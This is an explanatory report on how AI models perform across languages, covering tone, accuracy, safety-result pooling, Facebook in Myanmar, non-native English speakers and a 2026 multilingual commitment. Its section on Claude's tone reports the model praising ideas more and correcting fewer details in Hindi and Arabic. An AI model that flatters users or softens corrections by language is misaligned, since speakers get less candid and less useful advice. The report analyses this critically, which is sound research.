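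Hsu and colleagues' filter had an F1 score 0.17 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of a leading general-purpose filter of the same size. The lead was 0.66 for scams, which often imitate messages from Taiwanese shops and government agencies. The local filter was slightly weaker on two English tests. Hsu and colleagues chose the risk categories and built the training data and the Taiwanese test, which probably gave their filter an advantage. They believe that a filter needs a base model that already knows Taiwanese culture. To test that, they would have to train a general-purpose model on the same safety examples and see whether it still missed the scams.

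## Observations of deployed systems and the people who use them

Audits show how models handle prompts that researchers chose, many of them harmful or made to look harmful. Most people ask for more ordinary things, and the companies that run chatbots can study the answers. In July 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, behaves differently in different languages. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, suggested that people who want a friendlier tone might change their language settings. The reports drew on Anthropic's own study, *Claude’s values across models and languages*.

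### Claude's tone in 20 languages

The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which people asked for something with no single right answer, such as advice on a new job. They drew equally from three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. According to Tran, the sample covers two weeks in May 2026.

The aim was to find out which values the answers reflected. An answer that corrects a date reflects accuracy, for example, whatever the model does or doesn't believe. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had found in earlier Claude conversations. They merged these into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in every conversation. They then used a statistical method to find values that tend to occur together, which produced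 four scales with a group of values at each end:

| Scale | Closest to the first end | Closest to the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the user, or caution about risks | Arabic | English |
| Warmth, or rigour | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth, or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour about uncertainty, or a polished result | Dutch | Indonesian |

Languages differed most on the second and fourth scales. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite phrases and humour, and praised people's ideas more. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

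People who write in Hindi and people who write in English may want different things, so the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's cheerfulness was therefore probably not just a response to cheerful requests.

The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values between conversations, and an average is a poor guide to any single conversation. In the study's comparison of models, Opus 4.7 leaned furthest from the overall average, by 0.24 standard deviations towards caution. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of that model's conversations would be more cautious than average, instead of half.

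Claude also did the labelling, which may have distorted the comparison between languages. Zhou and colleagues found that LLM judges give systematically higher marks in some languages, and a model labelling warmth could have a similar bias. Arabic has many set courtesies that a native speaker might barely notice but Claude might count as warm. Human reviewers in Huang and colleagues' study judged 98.8% of Claude's labels accurate, but Claude could still have applied different standards to Hindi and English.

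### Whether the differences are a fault

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms. Alternatively, training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or some languages' training text may contain more professional writing, which reflects different values.

Politeness and humour could well fit local norms. Correcting fewer details is harder to defend, because a correction is as useful to a tenant who has misread a lease in Arabic as in English.

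The scales can't distinguish these cases, because a conversation's position depends on the balance between the two ends. Suppose Claude reviews a business plan in English with three criticisms and one compliment. A Hindi review with the same three criticisms and three compliments would be closer to the warm end, even though it is just as useful to the reader. A Hindi review with only one of the criticisms and one compliment might score about the same, but the reader would miss two useful criticisms. Researchers could tell the difference by planting errors in a plan, asking for a review in each language and counting how many Claude mentions. Native speakers could rate the tone separately.

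The magazine The Argument put survey questions to several models in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish, and found mostly secular, liberal answers in all six, which suggests that models don't generally adapt their opinions to local norms. For example, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's, although many people around the world believe it should. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's moral judgements in several languages with large surveys of the public. The judgements varied by language but did not preserve the differences between countries.

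A model's answers can differ between languages without reflecting what the speakers of each language think. This mismatch isn't always a fault, since few parents would want a chatbot to tell their daughter that her brother's schooling matters more than hers because she asked in Hindi. Language is also a poor guide to local norms, since people in Morocco and Iraq both write in Arabic but have different norms.

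### Accuracy by language

Accuracy is easier to compare than tone. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, lists the scores of its late-2026 models in 14 languages besides English. The test is Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score, so 100% would mean no gap. French is a high-resource language, and Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, is a low-resource one:

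| Model | French | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.7% | 87.0% |

The best model is nearly as accurate in Yoruba as in English, but the gap is much larger for Haiku, the smallest model. Reporting scores as percentages of the English score can make such gaps look less serious than they are. If Haiku got 90% of the English questions right, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, and its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%. A Yoruba speaker who wants nearly the same accuracy as an English speaker has to use a larger model, which usually costs more, and may also need more tokens.

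Scores in low-resource languages have risen a lot in a short time. In an earlier version of the table, Anthropic put Haiku 4.5 at 95.7% in French and 52.7% in Yoruba. Some of the improvement may come from a change of test. The earlier test used professional translations in all 14 languages, while Global-MMLU combines human and machine translations. The newer scores also leave out questions that the model didn't answer or that safety filters blocked. These make up to 1.7% of the total, slightly more than Fable's gap between English and Yoruba.

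Both tests are translations of MMLU, so a high score in Yoruba doesn't show that a model knows much about Nigeria. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the slightly older Fable 5.1, adds a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The model averaged 93.0% on this test and 94.0% on Global-MMLU. This is encouraging for speakers of Indian languages, although a model with a high average could still be weak in one of the 11 languages.

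### Protection by language

Developers can also hide a gap between languages by pooling safety results. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and reported one figure for all seven. With the instructions Claude has on its own website, 99.53% of the answers were harmless. If each language had the same number of prompts, that figure could mean 99.9% in six languages and 97.3% in the seventh. Speakers of the seventh would get harmful answers 27 times as often as speakers of the other six. None of the seven is an African language, although audits found that some companies' models did worst in Swahili.

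Facebook's record in Myanmar shows what can happen when a company's protections don't cover a language. In August 2018, a year after soldiers drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims from their homes, Reuters reported that Facebook had failed to control hate speech in the country. In early 2015, only two of the people who reviewed posts for Facebook could read Burmese. The site's translation tool turned a Burmese post that called for killing Muslims into the English sentence "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." A reviewer who relied on that translation would have seen nothing to remove, though an English-speaking reviewer could have recognised the threat immediately if it had been written in English.

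Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a system that stores Burmese letters differently from the international standard, which made harmful posts harder to detect automatically. In 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. Translation software is much better now, but a company still needs people who can read a language to check whether its filters work.

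### People who write in English as a second language

People who get poor answers in their own language can often switch to English. The tenant in Izmir might do so, but could then get advice about American leases. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models serve non-native English speakers as well as they serve native speakers.

They recruited 124 people to write prompts for ten kinds of task. Each writer saw a task and the answer it should lead to, and supplied the missing text. This gave 12,519 prompts, with many versions of the same request from people with different first languages. The researchers sent them to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and an early Claude model, Sonnet. They then added a line to the instructions telling the model to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. Sometimes the line was true of the writer and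 sometimes it was false. The table shows accuracy on tasks with a definite right answer:

| Line about the writer | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, non-native | Sonnet, native | Sonnet, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| True | 94% | 93% | 88% | 63% |
| False | 94% | 93% | 63% | 87% |

Without the extra line, the writer's first language made very little difference. GPT-4o did slightly better for native speakers, and the gap grew to two points when the researchers compared people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States with everyone else.

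Sonnet's accuracy fell to 63% whenever the instructions described the writer as non-native, even when this was false. That description affected Sonnet far more than the writing itself did. Reusens and colleagues found that Sonnet had answered several questions in other languages, such as Spanish, French or Indonesian. The automatic scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their language, but an answer in Indonesian wouldn't help a Turkish speaker who asked in English. The other models changed by three points at most, so the paper's general claim that this description makes answers worse for non-native speakers depends heavily on Sonnet's results.

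On other tasks, the models did better for non-native speakers. When asked to infer the rating a writer intended for a food review, GPT-4o was right for 84% of the non-native writers' reviews and 77% of the native writers', partly because it took native speakers' reviews to be more favourable than they had meant. This was the only task that depended on opinion, so the result may not apply to other tasks.

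The models also scored higher for non-native speakers when the task called for longer text. But the researchers scored each answer by its similarity to the model's answer to the original prompt. In a paraphrasing task, non-native writers had stayed closer to the original wording, which would have made the model's answers more similar too. The higher scores therefore don't show that non-native speakers got better text.

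All five models are old, and most of the writers spoke very good English. People with weaker English might see larger differences. The result for Sonnet is also a warning to developers who give a model information about its users, since a note about a user's first language could change the answers more than the user's English does.

### Four meanings of fairness

Whether a system treats speakers of different languages fairly depends on what they should have in common:

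| Meaning | What fairness would require | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Answers are equally accurate and useful | A small model makes twice as many mistakes in Yoruba |
| Equal price | The same content costs the same | A Hindi user pays for more tokens |
| Equal protection | Safeguards against harm work equally well | A moderator can't recognise a threat in Burmese |
| Respect for local norms | Answers suit the way speakers talk and live | A chatbot asks personal questions that its users find intrusive |

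Equal quality across languages can conflict with respect for local norms. In an example from Anthropic, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

Suppose a user asks Claude to review a plan for a tea shop, and the plan leaves out the rent. In Russian, Claude says the figures are useless without the rent. In Hindi, it praises the idea and suggests that the owner might also think about rent. Both answers mention the problem, and each may be in the style its reader prefers, but the Hindi speaker is more likely to sign a lease without redoing the figures. If Claude were as blunt in Hindi as in Russian, it would convey the danger equally well, but many Hindi speakers might find it rude and stop listening.

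A developer can reduce the conflict by requiring the same criticisms in every language and letting only the wording vary. Some conflict remains because the wording also conveys how serious a problem is. A Hindi speaker may know that "might also think about" is a polite way of saying that the plan won't work, in which case both readers have learned the same thing. To find out whether they have, researchers would have to ask people what they understood and what they would do next, because comparing the two texts, as an LLM judge does, would not be enough.

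### The 2026 joint commitment

Several of the companies whose models appear in these studies have promised to improve them in more languages. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (21 September 2026) presented a joint commitment with 60 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and the OpenAI Foundation. Research groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and AI4Bharat, which works on Indian ones, also signed, as did Senegal's digital ministry, the British foreign office, Unicef and the World Bank. Meta and Alibaba, the makers of Llama and Qwen, are not on the list, although many developers build on their models.

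The text, in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal for the next five years. An estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in today's models should be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". Speech matters because many people find typing difficult or impractical. The signatories undertook to speed up work in four areas within the first year:

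- shared language data that anyone can use under open licences
- benchmarks that measure progress towards the goal
- models and applications that any developer can use
- safe ways of reaching people, with protection for their privacy, their consent and their control over their data

The commitment responds to real gaps in data and testing, and calls for investment in local organisations and research, which could give speakers more say over what counts as a good answer. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the foundation had recently warned that if a pregnant Malawian woman said her water had broken, a model might translate this as her having "thrown away water". Recordings and translations from Malawian speakers would help developers find and fix such errors.

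The goal is for the tools to work well enough for people "to accomplish what matters to them", but the text doesn't set a level of accuracy or a limit on the gap with English. It mentions cheap devices, but not the higher cost of using a model in a language that needs more tokens. Its safety promises mainly concern how organisations collect and use data, and they don't commit companies to publishing the rate of harmful answers in each language.

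Each signatory decides what to contribute. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track these promises and that the Gates Foundation may press partners to fill the larger gaps. The signatories have given themselves a year to agree on how to run the coalition.
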